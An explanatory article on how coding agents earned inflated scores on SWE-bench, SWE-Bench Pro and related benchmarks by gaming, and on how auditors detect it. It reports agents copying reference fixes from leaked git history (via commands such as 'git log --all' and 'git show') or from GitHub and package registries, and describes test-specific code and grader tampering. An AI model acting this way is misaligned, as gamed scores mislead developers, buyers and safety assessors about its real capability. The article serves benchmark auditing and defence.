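# Coding agents whose high benchmark scores came from gaming the tests

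## How a coding benchmark turns an agent's work into a score

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers and researchers rank coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automated tests that check the agent's code. The best-known family of benchmarks began with SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering), which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). Its main score is the resolved rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the tests.

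In 2025 and 2026, researchers documented agents that passed benchmark tasks in ways the designers had not meant to reward. Some copied the known solution, some wrote code that satisfied only the tests, and some tampered with the environment where the tests ran. This is called gaming, or reward hacking in the research literature, and it can produce a high resolved rate just as solving the tasks properly can. Judging whether an agent earned its score requires knowing how the score is calculated, which a single task can show.

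### From a bug report to a task

Pytest is a popular program for testing Python code. Its source code is in a repository, a folder of files with a full history of their changes, which a program called git records. Each saved change, called a commit, has an author, a date and an identifying code, and anyone with the repository can restore the files to their state at any commit. Users report pytest bugs by opening an issue on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. A developer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they accept it.

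Issue 6189 concerned the names that pytest gives to tests. A function called `getmodpath` joins the parts of a name with dots, as in `TestX.testmethod_one`. When a name contained a dot followed directly by an opening bracket, the function deleted the dot. The commit that put this right, *Merge pull request #6202 from linw1995/fix_getmodpath*, replaced two lines of the function with one:

```
-        s = ".".join(parts)
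-        return s.replace(".[", "[")
+        return ".".join(parts)
```

Text in this form is a patch, which lists the lines to remove (marked with a minus) and the lines to add (marked with a plus). A program can apply the patch to the old files to produce the new ones. The same commit extended one of pytest's own tests to run a method with the argument `.[` and require the name `TestY.testmethod_two[.[]`. The old code returns `TestY.testmethod_two[[]`, so the test fails on the old code and passes on the new.

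Jimenez and colleagues used a script to turn thousands of such episodes into tasks. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. Then they ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the tests did not call functions that the fix had introduced, since no one could guess those functions' names. This left 2,294 tasks, 119 of them from pytest.

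For each task, the script splits the developers' change in two. Edits to test files become the hidden tests, which the grader will run and the agent is not meant to see. Everything else becomes the reference fix, which most papers call the gold patch. The task description is the issue's text plus any comments posted before work on the fix began. Jimenez and colleagues set that cut-off to keep discussion of the solution out of the description. But the copies of the repository they stored keep its complete history, including later commits.

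### The agent's run

The agent starts from the base commit, the state of the project just before the fix. It works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs that the evaluator creates afresh from a stored image, so that every run begins from the same point. Around the model sits the harness, ordinary software that hands it the task, offers it tools, carries out its commands and returns the output. (Many papers say "scaffold".)

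*SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs, describes a typical setup. The prompt contains the issue, the repository, the available tools, the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction not to modify the tests. The model takes one action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the output, and continues until it submits. For its own comparison of models, the SWE-bench team uses a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line.

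Most of an agent's work is finding the code to change. The median task in the original benchmark has a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, and the reference fix changes about 15 of those lines. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. Harness quality used to matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. The effect is mostly smaller with stronger models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses each. Two models' scores varied by less than two percentage points, while the third's varied by 7.5.

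A finished run produces a patch, which contains the agent's changes to the code and goes to the grader. It also produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and command outputs.

### Grading

The grader is the program that runs the tests and records a pass or a failure. In the procedure Jimenez and colleagues described, the grader restores the repository to the base commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. It then compares the results with two lists written when the task was created.

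Fail-to-pass tests, such as the extended pytest test, failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They check whether the agent has resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the agent has not broken something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the grader cannot apply. There is no partial credit. The resolved rate is then

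resolved rate = tasks resolved ÷ tasks attempted,

so that on a benchmark of 500 tasks each one is worth 0.2 percentage points. The denominator deserves a glance before anyone compares two scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its systems, and it notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The omissions probably change little. By Epoch AI's reckoning the 16 tasks could shift a score by 3.2 points at the very most, and by far less in practice.

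### What the grader does not check

Both lists concern how the finished code behaves. Suppose one agent reads `getmodpath`, works out why the dot disappears and deletes the faulty call, while another finds the developers' commit and copies it. They submit the same patch, so the grader records a pass for both. Their trajectories differ, but the grader doesn't use them.

The developers' commit is also easy to find. Pytest's public list of commits, *Commit Graph*, shows that the fix was merged on 18 November 2019 and version 5.3.0 was prepared the next day, so anyone who installs that version has the corrected line on their computer. The fixes for the other SWE-bench tasks are public too, because a pull request could become a task only if a public project had already merged it. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that develops coding models, shows a run in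 which the agent downloaded the repository of Django, a web framework, from GitHub and searched its commit messages for the feature named in the task.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues considered the form of cheating that seemed possible at the time, in which a model reproduces a newer version of a project that it saw in training. They compared tasks from before and after 2023, found little difference for most models (Claude 2 resolved 4.87% and 4.23%, respectively, when given the files that needed editing), and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" in this way. That was a reasonable conclusion for models that failed more than nine tasks in ten. It doesn't apply to looking up the answer during a run, because those models had no command line. They received the issue and some files as text and wrote a patch in reply. Agents with tools came later and were tested on tasks and repositories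 that had not been designed with them in mind.

This design gives an agent three ways to pass without solving the problem itself. It can copy the fix after finding it during the run in the repository's history or on the web. It can write code just for the tests, such as a line in `getmodpath` that checks for the one name in the hidden test and returns the expected string, leaving the bug in place for every other name. It can also alter the grading environment so that the program that runs the tests, or a library the tests depend on, produces a pass whatever the submitted code does.

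### The benchmarks since 2023

Each successor to SWE-bench was built to fix problems in its predecessor, and for some years those problems had little to do with gaming. OpenAI suspected that the original benchmark understated agents' abilities. In August 2024 it reported that 93 software developers had screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the screening. OpenAI also warned at the time that the tasks were probably already in the training data of models trained on internet text.

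That warning was one starting point for *SWE-Bench Pro*, which the company Scale AI published in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) wanted harder and less familiar tasks. Their reference fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas the fix in 161 of the 500 Verified tasks changed only one or two lines. They chose public projects with copyleft licences to reduce the risk of memorisation, in which a model reproduces a fix it saw in training. These licences oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, and the researchers expected AI developers to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The licence does not, however, stop an agent with network access from opening the project's GitHub page during a run.

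Deng and colleagues also bought private code from start-ups and used it to make 276 tasks with no public answers. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of business codebases. They may well be right, but the private tasks differ from the public ones in both the code and the secrecy of the answers, so we can't tell from these two figures how much each difference contributed.

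SWE-Bench Pro V2 (October 2026) is the first benchmark in the series designed with gaming as a main concern. Dan and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. They blocked all network access during the run except the connection to the model, and graded each patch in a fresh container, whereas the original harness ran the tests in the container the agent had just used.

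| Benchmark | Published | Tasks | Best result in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865, of which 731 public | 43.6% of the public tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5) |

The last figure means that Claude Opus 5 failed four of 642 tasks. The network was closed and grading took place in a clean container, so a score close to 100% is not in itself a sign of gaming. Dan and colleagues concede, however, that their protocol cannot rule out memorisation, because the fixes are older than the models.

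### Who relies on the scores

AI developers publish these figures when they release a model, and practitioners use them to choose models and harnesses, according to Dan and colleagues. Two scores published for the same benchmark can come from different versions of the test, though buyers who compare them usually assume the test was the same. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, says that the evaluators modified the official SWE-Bench Pro image to keep agents from reading the answers in the git log. A competitor's score from the unmodified image would also be labelled SWE-Bench Pro.

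Safety assessors also use the scores. In 2024, OpenAI began using SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. The worry then was that, because of faulty tests, a model might be more capable than its score suggested. Gaming has the opposite effect and inflates the score, and an assessor who sees only the resolved rate cannot tell which error is larger. OpenAI withdrew from both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, but the tasks, their public answers and the scores remain in circulation.

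## When a high score should prompt an audit

In May 2026, Poolside reported that Laguna M.1, a model still in training, had gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger and more mature models. Staff suspected gaming because its results on other benchmarks had not risen too. They soon found that the task images still contained the repository's later history, and that the agent was searching it for the developers' fix. In one trajectory, it searched the commit messages on every branch for `ensure_type`, opened the matching commit and read the whole change.

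The jump in score had led the staff to one route, the later history, which they removed. They found the others by continuing to read samples of runs, in which the agent looked for fixes on GitHub and, after they blocked GitHub, in package registries and web archives.

Most people who judge a score see less than Poolside's staff did, because published results often leave out the patches and trajectories. Six warning signs can justify a closer look. Three are visible in the scores: a sudden jump, a gain on only one benchmark, and a score unusually high for the model's size. The other three can only be seen in the patches or trajectories: patches nearly identical to the reference fix, very few exploratory steps, and passes on tasks whose tests require something missing from the instructions.

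### Signs in the scores

A sudden jump in score is most informative within a single training run. Laguna M.1 was undergoing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, typically for passing the tests. Once an agent finds a shortcut that passes more often than solving the task properly, training makes the shortcut more common. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on this kind of training, gives figures for an early training run in which the agent could find reference code in its environment. On one set of tasks, the agent copied that code in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These figures imply that an attempt that copied the code was about five times as likely to earn the reward as one that didn't.

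Auditors can also look for the shortcut directly in the commands an agent runs. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B in SWE-bench images that still held future commits, and tracking the problem by counting commands such as `git log --all` in the trajectories.

A jump between two published models is weaker evidence, because scores across the field have been rising fast. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best results on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that pace, one would expect a gain of roughly 20 points over the previous quarter's best model.

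It helps to check whether scores on other benchmarks rose too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and a gain that broad is hard to attribute to one leaky set of tasks. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent comparison using public data, put the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, where it raised the possibility of memorisation. Only the extra month or two on SWE-Bench Pro needs a separate explanation, and the estimate has a wide margin of error.

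The comparison works only if the other benchmarks do not share the leak. Poolside later found the same unpruned history in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. An agent that had learned to search for future commits could have raised its scores on all of these, which would have looked like a general improvement. Tasks with no public answers make a better comparison. The private part of SWE-Bench Pro is one source, although its tasks may also be harder.

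The third sign is a score that is unusually high for the model's size. Larger models generally do better, so a small model near the top of a ranking needs explaining. IQuest-Coder-V1 is an open family of coding models whose largest member has 40 billion parameters, according to a news summary titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*. Its developer first claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, above the 80.9% that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave as the state of the art in February. A technical review, also titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, reports that the developer had used outdated environment images in which the model could read future commits, and that a rerun in the official environment gave 76.2%.

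It would therefore have been reasonable to suspect the score because of the model's size, but the leak accounted for only about five points. The corrected score was still within the range of the best scores from models of any size over the preceding six months. The developer had trained the models on commit histories to teach them how software changes over time. That could make a small model unusually good at fixing bugs, but it could also have shown the model some of the fixes in the benchmark, and we can't determine which from its size.

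### Signs in the patches and trajectories

If the patches are available, one can compare them with the reference fixes. A simple measure is Jaccard similarity, which *SWE Atlas* (2026) applies to the lines that each patch adds:

similarity = distinct lines added by both patches ÷ distinct lines added by either.

A similarity of 1 means the added lines are identical, and 0 means the patches share none. The pytest fix from issue 6189 adds one line, `return ".".join(parts)`. An agent that worked out the bug for itself would probably add exactly that line and score 1. High similarity is therefore poor evidence of copying on small fixes, and SWE-bench Verified has many of them. It is stronger evidence when the reference fix is long and leaves the programmer many choices.

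*Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, describes a model that compares each patch with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the patch was memorised. Code reproduced word for word and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while the model discounts overlap that any competent solver would produce. A copied comment is good evidence of memorisation because its wording doesn't affect whether the patch passes the tests.

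Another way to allow for natural resemblance is to measure how often it occurs on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of security fixes, scores each patch for similarity to the developers' fix and flags anything at or above 0.75. This threshold flagged between 22.0% and 27.7% of patches from three families of models on SEC-bench, an older public benchmark, but only 0% to 1.4% on *PatchBench*'s own tasks. If the matches arose because competent programmers tend to write the same fix, the two rates should have been closer, unless the older tasks left less room for variation. *PatchBench* attributes the matches to memorisation, but a similarity score doesn't show whether the model remembered a fix or looked it up.

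An agent can read a fix and then write it differently, so low similarity doesn't rule out copying. *SWE Atlas* found only modest similarity among passing patches on its refactoring tasks and treated this as reassuring, but not as proof that the models had not memorised the answers.

The trajectories also show how much work came before the patch. Finding the right code usually takes an agent many steps, so a correct fix after very little exploration suggests that it already knew where to look. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a clear example from bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The researchers had left the project's full history in place. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look for the original fix, searched the commit log once for a related issue number and opened the commit it found. Its edits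 followed that commit almost line by line.

Short runs are common among honest successes, however, because an agent that understands the problem finishes early. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median solved run by the same model in the same harness. Long runs can also involve cheating. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, observed that agents usually begin with a real attempt and search for the fix once they are stuck. This happened mostly on the hardest tasks, where a reviewer would expect a long run anyway. The material an agent opened is therefore better evidence than the number of steps it took.

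The last sign is a pass that is hard to explain from the instructions alone. In a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 passed after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a parameter of this name had been introduced around Django version 4.1 and deciding to add it. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Together, they account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark.

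If an agent passes a hidden test that requires something the instructions don't specify, that is strong evidence that it had information from elsewhere, though the source may be innocent. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, reviewers found that an agent can often resolve an apparent gap in the instructions by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. The most useful tasks for detecting gaming are therefore those where the conventions don't help either. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions told agents to preserve application names exactly, but the hidden test expected `Sample` for an application stored as `Sample.app`. None of the agents that Dan and colleagues ran passed until the researchers corrected the instructions. A pass on the original version would have been enough to justify examining the agent's trajectory, whatever its total score.

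A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, in which a pass is evidence of cheating. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the team found that more capable models generally cheated more. If that holds on ordinary benchmarks too, a model's reputation for being capable is a poor reason to skip an audit of its high score.

### Testing the rule "too good to be true"

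Auditing only the scores that look too good to be true would include some honest results and miss many gamed ones.

Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 would be the first score to audit only if the number were all that mattered. The benchmark blocked the main ways to retrieve fixes or change the grading environment by using a closed network, clean grading containers, and a repository history with the fixes removed. The other ten systems also scored high, between 87.2% and 99.1%.

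Part of the rise from earlier scores also came from repairs to the benchmark. The old grader could not add the hidden tests if the agent had edited the same test-data file, even when its patch was correct. Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, lost 44 runs to this problem on the original benchmark and none on the repaired one.

An alarm about copying from the web would have been false, but memorisation is still possible, and the evidence from related benchmarks is mixed. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested what models could recall when given a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, but not the repository. Every model showed clear evidence of earlier exposure on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. OpenAI ran a similar check on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model could produce a complete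 reference fix word for word, but the models OpenAI tested were older than Opus 5.

The opposite error is to trust a score that looks normal but includes hundreds of copied fixes. While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for nearly 16 points on the 731-task benchmark. The model could evidently solve many of the tasks without copying, so the number of copied fixes overstates how much the score was inflated. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reported copying on a similar scale at Cursor, which makes a code editor. One model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs.

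Comparing a score with earlier ones may not reveal gaming. If agents earned the earlier scores in the same leaky environment, those scores are inflated too, and a gamed score can fit the trend.

Replication by another team has the same weakness. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran models from seven families in their own harness and matched or exceeded 61 of 66 published scores. They also found that the public SWE-Bench Pro containers leaked future commit history, which raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9 points. A second team using the same containers would reproduce the inflated scores. A difference of that size wouldn't stand out either, because changing the harness can move a score by as much. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied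 fixes from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### What the size of a score can establish

A score sets an upper limit on how many points gaming could have added. Gaming can account for at most five points of a 5% score, but it could in principle account for almost all of a 90% score. High scores therefore deserve more attention, even when nothing about them is surprising.

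A score is more informative if someone has counted the tasks that agents cannot solve from the instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit, put that share at 15% to 24%, which would limit an honest agent to between 76% and 85%. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored above this range with the leaks open (87.1%) and below it with them closed (73.0%). The limit is approximate because an agent may guess an unstated requirement correctly. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken can't be subtracted from 100% to get a similar limit, because it includes tasks with weak tests, which are easier to pass.

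Below such a limit, the total score does not show how the agent passed, and small amounts of gaming cannot be detected from it. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, searched logs it had collected for other purposes. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found two that OpenAI's o3 had solved after reading a newer version of the code, and five where o4-mini had passed the tests without a genuine fix. These cases were worth 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points, and CAISI found them because it searched the logs without waiting for a suspicious score.

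In a random audit, a reviewer reads a random sample of passing runs from every agent, including those whose scores look normal. Audits triggered by suspicion examine only unusual results, so they cannot show how common gaming is among the rest. They also put newcomers under more scrutiny than established developers, whose high scores are expected. Random sampling treats all developers alike and can reveal ways of gaming the tests that no one has thought of, which is why Poolside now reviews samples continuously.

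How many runs to read depends on how rare the gaming is. If a fraction *g* of an agent's passes involve gaming, the chance that *n* randomly chosen passes include none of them is approximately

(1 − *g*)ⁿ.

For the model in which Jain found copying in 63% of passes, a random sample of five passes would miss it less than 1% of the time. Rare gaming is much harder to catch. A reviewer who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 runs at random would have a roughly 59% chance of missing all five cases that CAISI found, and would need to read more than 220 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and recommends using models to help read the logs.

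If a reviewer reads the trajectories of 30 randomly chosen passes and finds no gaming, up to about 10% of all passes could still be gamed, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a score of 80%, that is up to eight percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises all the gaming in the sample.

Outsiders can draw such a sample only if the evaluator publishes the trajectories. The SWE-bench project hosts logs and trajectories for its leaderboard submissions. After users discovered the leak in the git history, they could check these records to see how much it had affected the results already posted.

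## Checking whether the agent copied the existing fix

An agent that copies the developers' fix usually finds it in the repository's history or on the web. The history is easier to check, because an auditor who has the test environment can see whether that history contains the fix before reading any trajectories.

### How git keeps later commits

Benchmark builders usually copy a project's whole repository and then set it back to the base commit. This returns the project's files to how they looked before the fix, but it doesn't delete the later commits, which stay on the disk in a hidden folder called `.git`.

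The reason is how git links commits, which Gui describes. Each commit stores the identifying codes of its parents, the commits directly before it. Git can follow these links only backwards in time, so it can't get from the base commit to the fix without a newer starting point. References, which are names such as branches and tags that each point to a commit, can provide one.

Suppose someone builds a task from the pytest fix for issue 6189. They clone the repository, which means copying it from GitHub with its history, and reset it to the base commit. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

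```
older commits --- base commit --- fix --- release 5.3.0 --- newest commit
                      ^                         ^                 ^
                    master                  tag 5.3.0       origin/master
```

The reset moved the local `master` branch back to the base commit, but the tag `5.3.0` still marks the release that followed the fix. The remote-tracking branch `origin/master` also still records where the GitHub branch stood when the builder cloned it. A builder who runs an ordinary `git log` won't see the fix, because the command lists only the current commit and those before it. To list the fix as well, the builder can run `git log --all`, which starts from every reference, including tags and remote-tracking branches.

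The builder might respond by removing the remote, which is the repository's link to GitHub. That deletes `origin/master`, but git can still reach the fix from the tag. If the builder deletes the tag too, `git log --all` no longer lists the fix. But the newest commit's hash is still in the reflog, which records the commits that each reference has pointed to. Cloning put `master` on that commit before the reset moved it, and git can reach the fix from there. Git also saves a temporary pointer to the commit `master` was on before the reset.

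Even after the builder clears the reflog and the temporary pointers, the later commits stay in git's storage as unreachable objects, meaning that no reference leads to them. Anyone who knows a commit's hash can open it with `git show`, and anyone who doesn't can list the unreachable commits with other commands. Git deletes these objects only when it prunes its storage. By default, pruning spares recent objects and everything still listed in the reflog.

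| What still leads to the fix | Command that exposes it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-tracking branch | `git log origin/master` | Removing the remote |
| Tag on a later release | `git log --all` | Deleting the tag |
| Reflog | `git reflog` | Expiring its entries |
| Pointer saved at a reset | `git show ORIG_HEAD` | Deleting the pointer |
| Unreachable objects | `git fsck --unreachable` | Pruning with no grace period |

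Pruning has to come last because git keeps every object that is reachable from anything else in the table. Superconductor, which runs coding agents on benchmark tasks, adopted this kind of cleanup after agents went looking for the merged pull requests. The cleanup keeps the history up to the base commit, so agents can still use git as a programmer would.

An auditor can test an image with three commands, run inside the repository before any agent has touched it:

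```
git rev-list --all --not HEAD
git reflog
git fsck --unreachable --no-reflogs
```

The first check lists commits that are reachable from some reference but are not in the current commit's history. Some may be harmless, such as old work on an abandoned branch, so the auditor has to look at their dates and contents. The second check shows where the references used to point, and the third lists what remains in storage with no reference to it. If none of the three finds a commit made after the base commit, the agent is unlikely to have found the fix in that repository. The auditor has to check any other copy of the project in the container separately.

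### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

Two public reports in 2025 showed that the SWE-bench team's code for removing later history did not work, though the team had believed it did. One was a blog post on bayes.net, *Claude 4 hacked SWE-bench by peeking at future commits*. The other was issue 465 in SWE-bench's GitHub repository, *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*, which Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, posted in early September. The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025) quotes him as having found "multiple loopholes".

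In one of the discovered runs, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on pytest-6202, the `getmodpath` task described earlier. The agent displayed commits from after the base commit. It then reasoned that later versions of pytest had already fixed the bug and that version 5.2.4, the version it was working on, needed the same fix. The one-line patch could not have revealed that the agent had looked at later commits, and the trajectory doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without them.

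Members of the SWE-bench team replied that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that it hadn't changed the overall trends. They had not noticed the problem in the many trajectories they had read, and said this was because only recent models had begun to exploit it. But their estimate came from a quick preliminary search, and they had no automatic way to check the existing trajectories. They may well have been right about the older agents on the leaderboard, but the estimate was a poor guide to later models.

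Copying was reportedly common in runs of IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer had to correct its score. RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, found that 24.4% of the model's trajectories had used `git log` to copy the answer (Machine Herald, 2026). With one run for each of the 500 tasks, that would be 122 runs. The corrected score was only 26 tasks lower, presumably because the model could solve many of the other tasks whose answers it had copied. The count may also include runs in which the agent read the log but gained nothing from it.

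According to Jain, the SWE-bench team repaired the images in two steps. Pull request 471 stripped the later history, and pull request 533 added further cleanup in early 2026. Neither changed copies that had already been downloaded, such as those used for IQuest-Coder-V1's first score and for the Cursor runs that Jain audited. The auditor therefore needs to know which version of the images the evaluator used, or to run the three commands on them.

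### The same leak in later benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro came out in the same month as Kahn's report, and its images had the same flaw. A user reported it in issue 7 of the benchmark's repository before the end of 2025. The images still contained the later history in 2026, when Poolside's Laguna M.1 learned to search it. Connor Adams, who works on evaluations at Poolside, opened issue 93, *Git Reward Hacking in SWE-Bench Pro OSS*, and Poolside submitted a repair in pull request 94. The problem had persisted in SWE-Bench Pro for months after the SWE-bench leak was closed.

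Poolside then examined related benchmarks and found that the leak took different forms. Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, had the same unpruned history as SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-PolyBench's published images didn't have the leak, but a team that built its own images with the benchmark's code would reintroduce it. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the other branches but left the tags. If a tag marks a release made after the fix, `git log --all` will show the fix, as it does for the pytest fix through the tag `5.3.0`.

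Software between a benchmark and its users can also contain the leak. Harbor, a framework for running agents on many benchmarks, uses adapters to convert each benchmark's tasks to its own format. Poolside submitted separate repairs for Harbor's SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench adapters. An evaluator who downloads a repaired benchmark through an unrepaired adapter may still get the old history.

### Datacurve's audit and its own benchmark

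Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers, counted how often agents used the git history in SWE-Bench Pro. The count was made in connection with Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, which Wenqi Huang and colleagues released in May 2026. EarlyTerms' *DeepSWE* reports that Claude Opus models had retrieved reference fixes from the git history in over 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* puts the rate at about 18% for one version of Claude Opus and adds that OpenAI's models did not retrieve fixes this way.

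The two figures may both be right, because the 12% is a share of all reviewed runs and the 18% is a share of one model's passes. However, both come from second-hand summaries, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in showing that the leading benchmark was flawed. Poolside's work supports the audit. It had independently found the same history in the same benchmark, and its trajectories contain the same commands that Mentat lists (`git log --all` followed by `git show`).

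DeepSWE is designed to avoid this leak. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's 113 tasks were written from scratch for 91 active projects, and their reference fixes were never merged. No later commit therefore contains a reference fix for an agent to copy. The agents also work without internet access.

Even so, Mentat reports a different problem with a test of an agent on DeepSWE. Someone published very low scores for one model, then withdrew them and admitted that the testers had added the acceptance tests to the repository before the agent started, so the model could read the tests it would be graded on. Mentat's summary blames the benchmark's own testers, but the body of the article mentions "an auditor", who could be an outsider. Mentat is also not reliable on every detail. It says a judge model scores DeepSWE, whereas Epoch AI describes hand-written programs that check the code's behaviour.

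If Mentat's account is accurate, the leak cannot explain the low scores, since an agent that can read the tests should do better. Mentat also mentions routing errors and a model left on its default settings while its rivals ran on tuned ones. Even if a benchmark's reference fixes stay secret, an evaluator can give agents an advantage by preparing the container in the wrong order. An auditor would catch this mistake by listing the test files in the container before the run and comparing them with the hidden tests.

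### Finding the fix on the web

Even after an evaluator removes the later history, an agent with network access can look up the fix online. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE in containers from which they had purged later commits and tags. Each model attempted every task three times. Three judge models then read the trajectories and voted on whether the agent had sought outside help and whether the help had been useful.

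With the network open and no instruction against looking things up, the judges found the following shares of runs:

| Model | Searched upstream, SWE-bench Multilingual | Found useful material | Searched upstream, DeepSWE | Found useful material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.2% | 28.4% | 74.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.3% | 60.4% | 44.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.8% | 63.7% | 60.5% | 6.8% |

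"Upstream" here means the original project's online repository, its discussions and its published packages. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where every fix is public, more than nine in ten of the runs that searched upstream found something useful. On DeepSWE, between 11% and 14% did. No reference fix was online for those tasks, so the successful searches presumably found related code. The agents also searched the local git history in many runs but never found anything useful, which suggests that the purge had worked.

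These figures cover three open models, and judge models made the decisions. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in the open-network setting, human reviewers agreed with the judges on 93% of the decisions about success. The pattern also matches Jain's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the git history was still in place. In that audit, the model looked up the fix online in 57% of runs and took it from git in 9%.

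The most direct form of web retrieval is to open the merged pull request. In one of Jain's examples, an agent working on a task from Druid, a database project, asked GitHub's API for the files changed in pull request 14092 and filtered the reply to show only the file names. An agent can learn where to work from the names alone, and the unfiltered reply also contains the changes to each file. Superconductor shows agents doing this with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, which can search issues and list pull requests. Superconductor describes 12 runs, ten with Grok 4.5 and two with Composer 2.5.

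Ludwig and colleagues list several other commands that give the same result. An agent can clone the project again into a temporary folder, download a single source file, or download a pull request as a ready-made patch. It can also add GitHub as a remote to its working repository and fetch the newer commits, which restores the later history that the evaluator had removed. A reviewer who sees `git show` display a later commit should therefore check whether the agent had fetched anything before concluding that the image already contained that commit.

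Agents can also copy the fix from package releases made after it, because packages for many languages include the project's source code. CAISI, the NIST centre that searched its logs for cheating, allowed internet access in its SWE-bench Verified runs so that agents could install the software their tasks required. NIST reports that some agents used this access to install newer versions of the project or read newer code on GitHub. They solved a task this way in at least 0.1% of the logs. This is far below Jain's 57%, but CAISI's runs used older models and its figure is a lower bound.

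An agent can also find working code in a release older than the base commit if a recent change introduced the bug. Poolside shows an agent trying to download version 4.3 of Astropy, a library for astronomers, to read one function as it stood before recent changes. The attempt ended with an error. An auditor who searches the trajectories only for version numbers above the base commit's would miss this attempt.

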